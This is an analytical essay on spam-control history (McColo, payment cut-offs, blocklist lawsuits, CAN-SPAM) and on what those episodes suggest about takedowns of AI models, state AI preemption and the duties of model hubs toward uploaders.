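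A million emails brought in about $7.80, while hiring someone else to send them cost a little under $80. At that price, a spammer would have paid more than $25,000 to sell $2,731.88 worth of pills. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators were probably sending the pharmacy spam for themselves, using computers they had already infected. They also noticed that the pharmacy emails went to almost the same mix of addresses as the emails that spread Storm itself, which only its operators would have sent.

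Such a business can't absorb much extra cost. If a defense had added a thousandth of a cent per message, a million messages would have cost an extra $10, which is more than they brought in. Blocklists already imposed a cost of this kind by making infected computers less useful. About 81% of the computers that reported back to Storm appeared on one leading blocklist at some point. Of those listed only after receiving their instructions, half were listed within an hour and a half.

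Spam costs other people far more than it earns spammers. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that it cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 of cost per dollar of revenue, and the true ratio is probably higher because the cost estimate covers only one country. Most of the cost is harm to end users, which Rao and Reiley put at $14–18 billion, according to *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million*. The time people waste on unwanted mail is hard to price, but even if the total is ten times too high, the cost is still about ten times the revenue.

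The low revenue is also a reason for optimism, because defenders only need to make spam unprofitable. Rao and Reiley thought that raising merchants' costs could make many campaigns lose money at the $20–50 per million emails that spammers then charged.

### The McColo shutdown

McColo, a hosting company in California, hosted the servers that controlled six major botnets. Its customers also included fake pharmacies and people distributing images of child abuse. Complaints to the company had achieved nothing. In November 2008 the Washington Post showed the results of an investigation to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, and on November 11 they cut it off. The computers in the botnets were still infected, but the botnets' operators could no longer tell those computers what to send.

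Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, cites reports that spam fell to as little as a third of its previous level after the shutdown. He checked this against seven weeks of records from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Ordinary mail stayed fairly steady, at 1.1 to 1.6 million messages on most weekdays, while spam dropped sharply and varied much less from day to day. Mail to nonexistent addresses, which the provider counted for some customers, fell from as many as 900,000 messages a day to about 50,000.

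This is a good natural experiment because the change was sudden, the provider had no part in it, and the steady flow of ordinary mail makes another cause unlikely. But not every operator saw a drop. In *McColo and SPAM*, a December 2008 exchange among network operators, one who received more than 2 million messages a day reported no decrease at all. Kelly (2008) replied that spam had fallen dramatically at his Irish hosting company. Clayton found that blocklists caught a smaller share of the remaining spam than before. This might partly explain the difference, since anyone who relied on blocklists alone would have seen less improvement.

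Kelly already saw spam gradually coming back. On February 7, 2009, less than three months after the shutdown, Hines wrote in *So Long McColo Lows, Oh Well* that the lull was over. He put the original drop at 50–75%. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) also found that spam had returned to its earlier volume, although 87% of the regions that sent it had sent less. By Kaspersky's count, spam's share of email in 2009 was the highest on record.

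The shutdown was still worth doing. Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate of 120 billion spam messages a day for 2008. If spam halved for only a month, there were about 1.8 trillion fewer messages to filter, and that required only two companies to drop a customer. But the botnets' operators were still free, their customers still wanted to advertise, and other companies had servers to rent. Repeated closures may have achieved more, since Kaspersky partly credited them for the decline in spam in 2010 and 2011.

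Removing an individual website does little good unless it happens quickly. Kanich and colleagues found that most people who clicked on a pharmacy link did so within a day of the email, and only about 10% took a week or more. If a host had removed the site after a week, the spammer would still have received about 90% of the visitors.

### Why banks were harder to replace than servers

If hosts are easy to replace, defenders need a target that is harder to replace. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues examined every service a spammer needs to turn an email into money. They collected almost a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010 and visited the sites. They made more than 100 purchases from sellers of medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software.

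One of their examples starts with a Viagra advertisement that a botnet delivered on October 27. The link led to a web address that someone had registered through a Russian company nine days earlier. A machine in China directed the browser to a website in Brazil. A payment page in Turkey took the card details, and a bank in Azerbaijan received the money. The pills arrived ten days later from a supplier in Chennai, India.

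Most of these services were cheap and plentiful. A web address could cost less than a dollar in bulk, and a server from a company that ignored complaints started at about $30 a month. Criminals sold access to infected computers in Asia for $5–10 per thousand. A bank account that could accept card payments was much harder to get. Checks by the bank and the card network took days or weeks, and few banks knowingly accepted such risky customers. Spammers also had little alternative to cards, because only Visa and Mastercard reached most of the Western customers they wanted.

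The team obtained payment details for 76 purchases, which had gone through 13 banks. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. That figure is partly an estimate, because Levchenko and colleagues weighted each seller by the amount of spam that advertised it and assumed that a seller used the same banks for all its sites. The team's later orders suggest that banks were scarce. Over the next four months many sellers changed banks, but almost always to another bank already in the study, and only one new bank appeared.

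Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks could refuse to pay the few banks that served spammers. Someone would have to keep making test purchases to identify these banks, but American banks could add a bank to their blocklist faster than a seller could open an account at a new one.

### What happened when sellers lost their banks

Visa tightened its rules for online pharmacies in 2011, and owners of well-known brands began making test purchases and reporting the sellers' accounts to the card networks. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) examined what happened when sellers lost those accounts. Over two years, the researchers attempted 676 orders from 40 sales programs, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling pirated software, and completed 429. They also learned the dates of about 170 complaints.

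All but a handful of the accounts that drew a complaint stopped appearing within 30 days. McCoy and colleagues then checked what happened the next time they tried to buy from the same program, and compared this with what happened after accounts went out of use without a complaint.

| What the program did next | No complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Used another account at the same bank, or an older one there | 36% | 10% |
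| Moved to a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Completed no further sale to the team | 18% | 21% |

The table covers only accounts that had already closed, so it leaves out the most direct effect of a complaint, which was to close the account. Among the sellers who held those accounts, complaints seem mostly to have led to a move to another bank and hardly ever to have stopped sales. Moving was expensive, though. Processors of risky payments commonly hold back 10% of a seller's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds. A seller that lost its account would probably also lose this money, which McCoy and colleagues say could exceed $1 million.

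The results differed greatly between pirated software and medicines. After a complaint about software, the team could buy nothing more in 6 of 16 cases. For medicines it was 4 of 32, a slightly smaller share than among the medicine accounts that had drawn no complaint. These numbers are small, but what the sellers wrote at the time supports them. "The sun is setting on the OEM era," one participant wrote on a Russian-language forum, using the trade's name for pirated software. A week later, news came that all the programs selling it had closed.

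McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign succeeded because one large manufacturer complained about every program and then pursued each new account. A bank that took on one of these sellers could expect trouble almost immediately. Two programs still survived because they dropped that manufacturer's products and kept selling pirated copies of other companies' software.

The complaints about medicines were less thorough, and the pharmacies had more money to spend on adapting. Some phoned new customers or demanded photo ID to weed out test purchases. This also drove away real customers, and one person who advertised for a pharmacy program reported that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Other sellers disguised their sales as cosmetics or groceries. When the study began in 2010, close to 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct label, but by its last two months close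 to 70% carried a false one. A few software sellers tried PayPal or Bitcoin instead of cards, without success. Cryptocurrency might work better now that more people own it.

McCoy and colleagues measured whether sellers could take payments, not how much spam they sent. Spam's share of email fell in 2012, but Kaspersky attributed most of the drop to better filters. There is therefore strong evidence that payment cut-offs hurt sellers, but fairly weak evidence that they reduced the spam reaching inboxes.

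### From Civitai to Hugging Face

Payment companies have also put pressure on Civitai, a hub where people share models that generate images. Some of these models reproduce the face and body of a particular person and can produce sexual images of that person without their consent. In 2025, Civitai responded to the pressure by banning models of real people. Some of the banned models then reappeared on Hugging Face.

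The pressure worked on Civitai because a commercial site needs to accept cards, but it had much less effect on the people who made the models. Closing a spam-advertised pharmacy's bank account cut off the money that made the spam worth sending. People who upload models, however, often give them away. When Civitai removed a model, its maker lost an audience but kept the file, and could upload it to another hub without weeks of bank checks or the risk of losing a deposit. Peer-to-peer archives of models also exist, so a model may remain available even if every commercial hub removes it.

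The reappearance of the models on Hugging Face shows that some of the abuse moved, but not how much, so the ban may still have reduced it. To find out, a researcher would have to compare downloads on both sites before and after the ban. Suppose the banned models had 10,000 downloads a week on Civitai and the copies on Hugging Face had 3,000. The ban might then have prevented up to 7,000 downloads a week, though some of those users would have found a copy on a third site. It would not have affected anyone who already had the files.

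A year later, Hugging Face still seemed to have a serious problem. Moon (2026), in *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, reported in July that researchers had found that "the majority of its models" would generate deepfakes without the subject's consent. This must refer to a narrower group than all 3 million or so models on the site, since many of them can't make images. A majority would be alarming if the researchers picked image models at random, but no surprise if they searched for models with celebrities' names in the title.

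A general image model that will produce deepfakes on request also differs from one trained to make them. A hub could remove the purpose-built models with little loss to other users, but removing every model that could make deepfakes might leave it with few image models. Moon's report is therefore some evidence that harmful models were easy to find on Hugging Face after the Civitai ban, but it is a poor guide to how many there were or where they came from.

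### One surviving copy

If a spammer sends a million messages and a filter stops 99% of them, only 10,000 arrive. Those still annoy the people who receive them, but the spammer earns about a hundredth of what he would have earned without the filter, while his costs stay the same. To make up the difference, he would have to send 100 million messages, which takes a much larger botnet or much more time.

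Suppose there are 100 copies of a dangerous model online and hubs remove 99 of them. Anyone who finds the last copy still gets the whole model. If ten people download it and post their own copies, there will be 11. If ten people then do the same with each of those, there will be 121, more than at the start. Removing 99% of the copies may therefore do little more than delay people who want the model, whereas removing 99% of spam ruins the spammer's business.

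The cost of stripping a model's safeguards makes little difference here, because only one person has to pay it, whereas a spammer has to keep paying for as long as he wants to sell.

The McColo shutdown had a sudden effect because the infected computers constantly needed new instructions. Downloaded models run without the hub, so shutting down a hub would probably reduce misuse less than the McColo shutdown reduced spam, even at first.

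How easy copies are to find matters as well as how many exist, because many people won't look for long. Suppose 10,000 people would use a model if it topped the search results on a popular hub, but only 500 of them would spend an evening looking for it elsewhere. If the hubs removed their copies and the only one left was on an obscure site, the number of users would fall by 95%. How much this reduced harm would depend on what the remaining 500 people did with the model.

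### How much leakage is tolerable

Some harms grow roughly in step with the number of people who misuse a model. Suppose those 10,000 people were all petty fraudsters who used the model to write scam letters, and each cheated two people a year. Cutting their number to 500 would reduce the number of victims from 20,000 to 1,000. The real reduction would be smaller, because the fraudsters who kept looking would be the most persistent ones, who probably cheat more people than the others do. But even half that reduction would be well worth having. For this kind of harm, a hub can miss a lot of misuse and still be useful, just as a spam filter can be useful without catching all spam.

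Removal does much less against a rare disaster that one person could cause. Suppose 10,000 people have a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Nearly all are merely curious, and each of these has a one in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The other ten are skilled and determined, and each has a one in 100 chance. The total risk is about 9.7% a year, and almost all of it comes from those ten.

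If hubs made the model hard to find and 9,900 of the curious people gave up, 99% of the users would be gone. But the risk would still be about 9.6%, because the ten determined people would keep looking. If the removal instead stopped 99% of people at random, determined or not, the risk would fall to about 0.1%. These numbers are invented, and real risks like these are very hard to estimate, but they show that the number of users a takedown stops can be a poor measure of how much it reduces the danger.

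For the most severe harms, almost any leakage is too much. It makes more sense to keep the model from having the dangerous ability, ideally in a way that survives further training, or to protect the other things an attacker would need.

Sexual deepfakes belong somewhere in between. A single image can do great harm to the person it shows, so even a few remaining users are a serious problem. But each user who gives up may spare somebody, and many potential users are probably not very determined. A teenager might make such an image of a classmate if it took two minutes on a well-known website, but not if he first had to find an obscure file and learn to run it. Removing the models from popular sites could therefore protect many people, though not everyone.

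### Where friction still helps

The spam studies suggest that payment cut-offs would work best against people who make money from misusing models. Some websites charge a fee to turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual image, and some criminals sell access to a model that writes scams. Like the pharmacies that McCoy and colleagues studied, these businesses need a steady stream of customers and an easy way for them to pay. Free models would still be available, but many customers pay because they don't want to set one up themselves. No one seems to have measured how such sellers respond to payment cut-offs, so this is an inference from spam.

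If that inference is right, the difference between the software and medicine campaigns also matters. Occasional complaints would mostly push these sellers to other payment companies, but someone who tested every seller and pursued each new account might shut many of them down. The software manufacturer was willing to do this because it was losing sales. Deepfake victims have an even stronger reason to complain, but they seldom have the money or contacts to make test purchases around the world, so a charity or public agency would probably have to do it.

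Hosts and payment companies can also make misuse harder when a model is too large to run at home. The user has to keep paying for rented machines, so a cloud company can interrupt the misuse by closing the account, much as the McColo shutdown interrupted the botnets. The user still has the model file and can look for another cloud company, but has to start again each time an account is closed.

A temporary reduction can be useful if somebody uses the time. After the McColo shutdown, spam stayed down for less than three months, and little of the benefit lasted. An equally long delay in access to a model that is good at finding software flaws would be more useful, because any flaws defenders fixed in the meantime would stay fixed. The delay would have to come before many people had downloaded the model, since those most likely to use it for attacks would probably be among the first to get it.

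Strict enforcement can also drive users from a host that can monitor them to one that keeps no records. Hugging Face can see which account uploaded a model and how many times people have downloaded it, and it has rules and employees who can respond to a complaint. If a group of users leaves for a site without records, fewer people may misuse the models, but it becomes harder to find out what the rest are doing. That tradeoff is usually worth accepting for sexual images of real people, because easy access causes so much of the harm. The choice is harder when the main concern is a few determined people, who will get the model from whichever site hosts it.

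## Who answers for wrong blocks, and what can law add?

Anyone who blocks abusers will sometimes block the wrong person. A bookshop whose newsletters stop arriving may never learn that its server is on a blocklist, and if it does, the list's operator can refuse to reconsider. Critics of spam control base their case on such errors. They accept that inboxes are much cleaner than they used to be, but object that private bodies achieved this by taking power over who may communicate, and that no court, regulator or voter reviews how they use it.

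The complaint is harder to dismiss now than when Lessig raised it in 1998. At that time, a sender could hope that most networks would ignore a carelessly run blocklist, but nobody can reach a Gmail user's inbox except through Gmail.

### e360's lawsuit against Spamhaus

In December 2003 Spamhaus, the British nonprofit that runs the most widely used blocklists, added an Illinois marketing company called e360 Insight and its head, David Linhardt, to its Register of Known Spam Operations. The register was for senders that at least three internet providers had thrown off for breaking their terms of use. According to *E360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (2007), an opinion of the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, e360 maintained that no provider had ever thrown it off and that it had told Spamhaus about the mistake without result.

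e360 sued in 2006 for defamation and interference with its business. Spamhaus answered with 14 defenses, one of them that an Illinois court had no authority over a British organization. A month later its lawyer told the judge that his client now wanted to "do absolutely nothing". "Do they want to lose?" the judge asked. He entered a default, which meant that the court would treat Spamhaus as liable without a trial. On September 13, 2006 he awarded e360 $11,715,000. The figure came from a sworn statement by Linhardt, who put his lost contracts at $2,465,000 and the lost value of his business at $9,250,000.

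The judge also forbade Spamhaus to list e360 again unless it had clear and convincing evidence that e360 had broken American law. e360 later complained that Spamhaus was ignoring the order and asked him to have Spamhaus's domain name suspended. He refused. *e360 Insight vs. The Spamhaus Project* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2006) explains that suspension would have cut off all of Spamhaus's lawful online activities as well as the one in dispute.

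By then Spamhaus had changed its mind and appealed. In August 2007 the Seventh Circuit upheld the default because Spamhaus had knowingly given up its defense, but it threw out the damages and the injunction. Linhardt's statement didn't show that the lost profits had ever been likely. The default established only that the label "spammer" was false when Spamhaus first applied it, so it didn't give e360 "a free pass for all time". The injunction would also have replaced Spamhaus's own test, whether providers had thrown a sender off, with a test of whether the sender had broken the law, and nothing in the case justified that change.

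After that, e360 only had to estimate its losses reasonably. Its claim rose to $135 million, fell to $122 million the week before trial, and was $30 million by closing arguments. The trial judge didn't believe Linhardt and awarded $27,002, made up of one month's payments from three customers and a dollar for each of two other claims. In *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project* (2011), the Seventh Circuit cut this to $3, a dollar for each of the three claims, because e360 had proved lost revenue but not lost profit.

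e360 formally won the case, though Spamhaus (2011) celebrated the outcome as a victory over a "spam sender". No court examined whether e360 belonged on the list. The courts also never decided whether they had jurisdiction over Spamhaus, because it had abandoned that defense. Nor did they consider Section 230(c)(2), an American law that protects companies that filter material they find objectionable. According to CircleID (2010), Spamhaus had a viable argument under this law, but it was lost in the procedural mess.

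Senders who sued mailbox providers directly did no better. Holomaxx, a bulk mailer, sued Microsoft and Yahoo over their filtering. Word to the Wise, a blog about email delivery, then described the providers' legal protection as "robust" and quoted a lawyer who thought such complaints would probably "fall on unsympathetic ears".

The 2011 opinion also shows how a block can leave no one responsible. Spamhaus didn't block mail itself. It published a free list and kept no record of who used it, so the judges doubted that its staff could say how many of e360's messages had failed to arrive. If a sender complains, the list's operator may say it only publishes information, and the provider that refused the mail can say it relied on a respected list. The courts would also have been little faster for an innocent company. The case took five years, and e360 was out of business before it ended.

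### Whole countries and small senders

Some blocks mostly affect people nobody has accused of anything. In 2001 AOL, which had 34 million users, refused all mail from the domain that Telecom Italia used for its business customers. Grosjean (2021), in *The day I blocked a nation from sending email…*, recalls trying for a couple of months to reach someone at Telecom Italia about its spam before asking AOL's management for permission to block the domain. About seven weeks after the block began, Telecom Italia called because a mayor wanted to email his mistress. The company eventually agreed to receive copies of AOL users' complaints, and its spam declined.

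This is one person's memory, which Spamhaus published twenty years later, and it may be embellished. If it is roughly right, the block achieved what months of phone calls had not. It also stopped a large part of Italian business from emailing AOL's users for weeks, and nobody paid attention until a politician got involved.

Such blocks may have fallen hardest on people with little influence. Lueg, Huang and Twidale (2006), in *Toward Understanding Sustainability and Usability of Email Communication*, called this possibility "digital redlining", after the American banks that discriminated against Black people in poor areas. They quoted a filtering company that told customers it was effective to block countries notorious for spam, and gave reasons for blocking China, Taiwan and South Korea. But they described the evidence of harm as often anecdotal, and were unsure whether digital redlining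 had ever been a major problem. A survey they cite found that 23% of email users worried about filters stopping mail they sent, but that figure doesn't show how much mail was lost. In *Mystery Meat revisited* (Lueg, Huang and Twidale, 2007), they still claimed only "some evidence" that blocking by origin made access to email less equal.

The evidence about small senders is just as thin. One contributor to CircleID called wide listings "draconian" and said they hurt small and medium-sized businesses, but gave this as an opinion. According to ITPro's *Millions of legitimate emails getting blocked by ISPs*, the email delivery company Return Path said that about one in five commercial emails that people had agreed to receive were being blocked worldwide. However, Return Path made its money from delivery problems, and its main example, the social network Friends Reunited, was not a small sender.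 Neither source compares small senders with large ones. A researcher could do this by sending the same messages from small and large senders' servers and checking which arrived.

There is at least good reason to expect administrators to block small providers more readily than large ones. *Modelling Incentives for Email Blocking Strategies*, a Cambridge study, derives formulas for when blocking an internet provider's outgoing mail server makes sense, given that this stops mail from all of the provider's customers. The answer depends on the number of legitimate users as well as the number of spam sources. Suppose two providers each have 50 infected customers, but one has 200,000 honest customers and the other has 500. Blocking either stops about the same amount of spam, but blocking the larger one cuts off 400 times as many honest customers. A sensible administrator would be more patient with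 the larger provider, so customers of the smaller one would lose their mail more often because of their neighbors' infections. The study also found some blocking practices in use to be irrational and counterproductive, so not every administrator made this calculation.

### Better inboxes and fewer ways to object

Gamba and colleagues think that as inboxes improved, email users and senders lost their organized ability to challenge filtering, a broader loss than that of individual messages. During the blocklist era, an administrator who disagreed with a listing could contest it in a public forum or help run a rival list, because outsiders could observe which addresses sent spam. Once the large providers' classifiers took over, outsiders lacked the private mail needed to check a decision and the data needed to build a competing filter. The providers also didn't tell senders why a message had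 failed to arrive.

The industry's main forum for delivery standards, the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG), meets in private and is closed to most senders. Gamba and colleagues contrast this with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates investment advisers and must invite public comments on its rules. People can also challenge those rules in court. Wealthy companies can still dominate such a process, but others can see them doing it and object.

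The argument about lost influence is persuasive, but it rests on comparing histories, and nobody has counted how many listings people successfully contested before and after. The early period also looks less open from a listed sender's perspective. An early critic, in Whirlycott's *The Spam Problem*, defined a blocklist as a way to reject mail "based on an unknown entity's unknown criteria". e360 says its complaints achieved nothing, and Telecom Italia's customers had no forum for complaints.

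Gamba and colleagues leave open whether inboxes could have improved without the loss of this capacity. Some of the loss was probably unavoidable, because a good classifier has to learn from mail that outsiders shouldn't read. But a provider can tell senders which rules they broke without revealing its users' mail, and M3AAWG could publish its minutes without making any spam filter worse.

### What happened to the state spam laws

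Legislatures could have set such duties, and American states did try to regulate spam. By 2003, 36 of them had anti-spam laws, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Twenty-two states required advertisers to put a label such as "ADV" in the subject line, which would have made filtering easy if advertisers had obeyed. Twenty-six let recipients sue. California and Delaware went furthest and banned unsolicited commercial email unless the recipient had agreed to it in advance, a system known as opt-in.

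Congress replaced most of this with the CAN-SPAM Act, which preempted (overrode) state laws on commercial email except where they dealt with deception. The Act banned misleading subject lines and required a physical address and a way to unsubscribe. Under this opt-out system, a company could email anyone until that person told it to stop. Congress made the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) the main enforcer but gave it no extra money or staff for the job. Ordinary recipients couldn't sue, and most spammers ignored the law.

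Issues in Science and Technology blames preemption for ending useful state experiments. That is partly fair, but there is little sign that the experiments were working. Spam was still growing in 2003, and a criminal who routed it through infected computers abroad had no more reason to fear Delaware's law than a federal one. The essay concedes that the states might not have found a solution either. The clearer loss was control over legitimate companies, which obey the law and would have had to get permission before sending. Twenty years later, Google and Yahoo restored some of that control by refusing mail from bulk senders who drew too many complaints.

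### The case for one national rule on AI

Companies that sold by email wanted preemption because they couldn't tell which state's rules applied to an address. Senator Ron Wyden, one of the law's sponsors, said that email doesn't stop at state borders and that a "state-by-state patchwork of rules makes no sense". AI companies now make the same argument. Issues in Science and Technology treats it as a tactic that industries use when state rules become expensive, though the argument can still be correct.

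*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) looked at how Congress had handled earlier technologies and found that one national rule makes most sense when an industry serves a single national market, when one state might effectively set policy for everyone, or when regulation needs expertise that only the federal government has. Developing large AI models fits the first description well, because a company trains a model once at great expense and sells it everywhere. Open-weight models fit it even better, because a hub can't usefully keep a file out of Colorado if anyone there can get a copy from someone in Utah.

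Much depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. When it took over nutrition labels, it wrote strict rules and let states enforce them, but it replaced Vermont's law on labeling genetically modified food with a far weaker standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress rarely removes state authority without supplying some federal rule. In September 2025 they thought sweeping preemption of AI laws was probably unnecessary, since most of the 107 AI laws that 41 states had passed the year before were narrow, such as bans on sexual deepfakes. They saw a better case for federal rules on what developers must disclose.

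Opponents of state AI laws have since tried several ways to block them. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported that they failed to get preemption into the annual defense bill in early December 2025. President Trump then signed an executive order that set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. In March, the White House released a plan that would preempt state laws and shield developers from lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). In July, the FTC proposed a statement that federal rules could override laws such as Colorado's AI Act, which Colorado had already replaced with a milder law in May.

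None of these steps is a statute. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption would need support from both parties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have been seeking that support. Their June 2026 draft bill would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, while barring states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

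Their FRONTIER Act is narrower. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the bill would stop states from adding substantive duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January, so her version may have a better chance than the earlier ones. As of November 29, Congress had not passed any of these proposals.

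If CAN-SPAM had set a floor for state laws instead of a ceiling, California and Delaware could have kept their opt-in rules, and everyone else could have seen whether those rules helped. But a floor gives companies less uniformity, and someone still has to decide which of two different laws is more protective.

The FRONTIER Act restricts state rules for developers, and a hub that only hosts other people's models isn't obviously a developer. So a state might still be able to require hubs to hear appeals, unless courts read "developer" broadly.

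### What a hub owes the people it removes

A hub that takes down a model has the same kind of power as a mailbox provider that refuses a sender, and the history of email suggests some duties that should come with that power. Suppose a hospital researcher uploads a model for reading pathology reports, and the hub removes it because a scanner mistakes it for a copy of a banned biology model. The hub should have published its rule in advance. It should tell the researcher which file it removed, which rule it applied and whether a person looked at the file. She should be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the decision and, if that fails, to someone outside the company. Outside review will matter more if Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, because the hub's owner will then compete with some of the publishers it judges.

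European law already requires most of this from services that host other people's material. Under the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, a hosting company that removes something must give the uploader a statement of reasons covering the facts, whether software helped make the decision, the law or company rule involved, and how to object. Services that also spread material to the public must accept free complaints for at least six months and can't use software alone to decide them. The uploader can then go to an independent dispute body, though its decision doesn't bind the company. Small firms are exempt from the complaint and dispute duties but must still give reasons.

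A public model hub appears to fall under both sets of duties because it stores files for its users and offers them to everyone, although the act's drafters had social networks and online shops in mind. Hugging Face is probably too large for the small-firm exemption. American law has no general equivalent, and Section 230 would probably protect a hub that removed a model in good faith. An American publisher mostly has to rely on the hub's terms of service.

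Formal duties can produce little more than paperwork. Gamba and colleagues cite early audits of a different part of the same act, which covers how large platforms rank content. Those audits found significant gaps between what companies documented and what researchers could observe. Model hubs are easier to check in one respect, because anyone can download a model and test it, whereas nobody outside Google can rerun Gmail's filter on Gmail's mail. But once a hub removes a model, the public can no longer download it there, so the hub would need to keep a copy that an outside reviewer can examine.

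A hub can remove a model before the appeal is finished. Thousands of people may download a dangerous model if it stays up for two weeks while the uploader argues, and no later decision can undo that. Wrongly removing the pathology model for the same period would set the researcher back two weeks. This favors removing first and reviewing quickly, at least for severe dangers. Speed is also part of the hub's duty. e360 went out of business before its lawsuit ended, and a wrong removal that lasts a year can likewise end a small project.

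The cost of reviews depends heavily on how many harmless models a hub flags by mistake. If it removed 30,000 of them, uploaders appealed a tenth of the removals, and each appeal took an hour, the hub would need 3,000 hours of staff time, or about a year and a half of one person's work. A company the size of Hugging Face can afford this, but a volunteer who maintains a shared list of dangerous models can't, so the hub that acts on such a list should handle the appeal itself. Otherwise publishers would face the problem e360 had, where Spamhaus made the accusation and others carried out the block.

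### What a hub can keep secret

People who run filters often reply, with some justification, that disclosing their criteria helps abusers adapt. A spammer who knows which words a filter counts will avoid them, and anyone who discovers a spam-trap address can use it to frame an honest sender. EU lawmakers accepted a limited version of this argument by exempting hosting companies from having to give a statement of reasons for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which fairly describes spam.

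The risk depends on what the hub publishes. Google told bulk senders exactly which authentication standards to meet and what complaint rate it would tolerate, but kept its classifier secret. A sender who adapted by drawing fewer complaints was doing what Google wanted. Similarly, a hub can announce that it removes models that give working instructions for breaking into computers. An uploader can honestly comply only by changing what the model does.

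The hub could keep most of the test questions secret, though, because an uploader could train a model to pass a known test. It could tell the uploader which kind of request the model failed on and show one or two examples, which it would then retire from the test. An outside reviewer could see the full set under a duty of confidentiality. The hub also needn't name the employees involved. e360 demanded the names of the people who had put it on Spamhaus's list, and some spammers might have used those names to retaliate.
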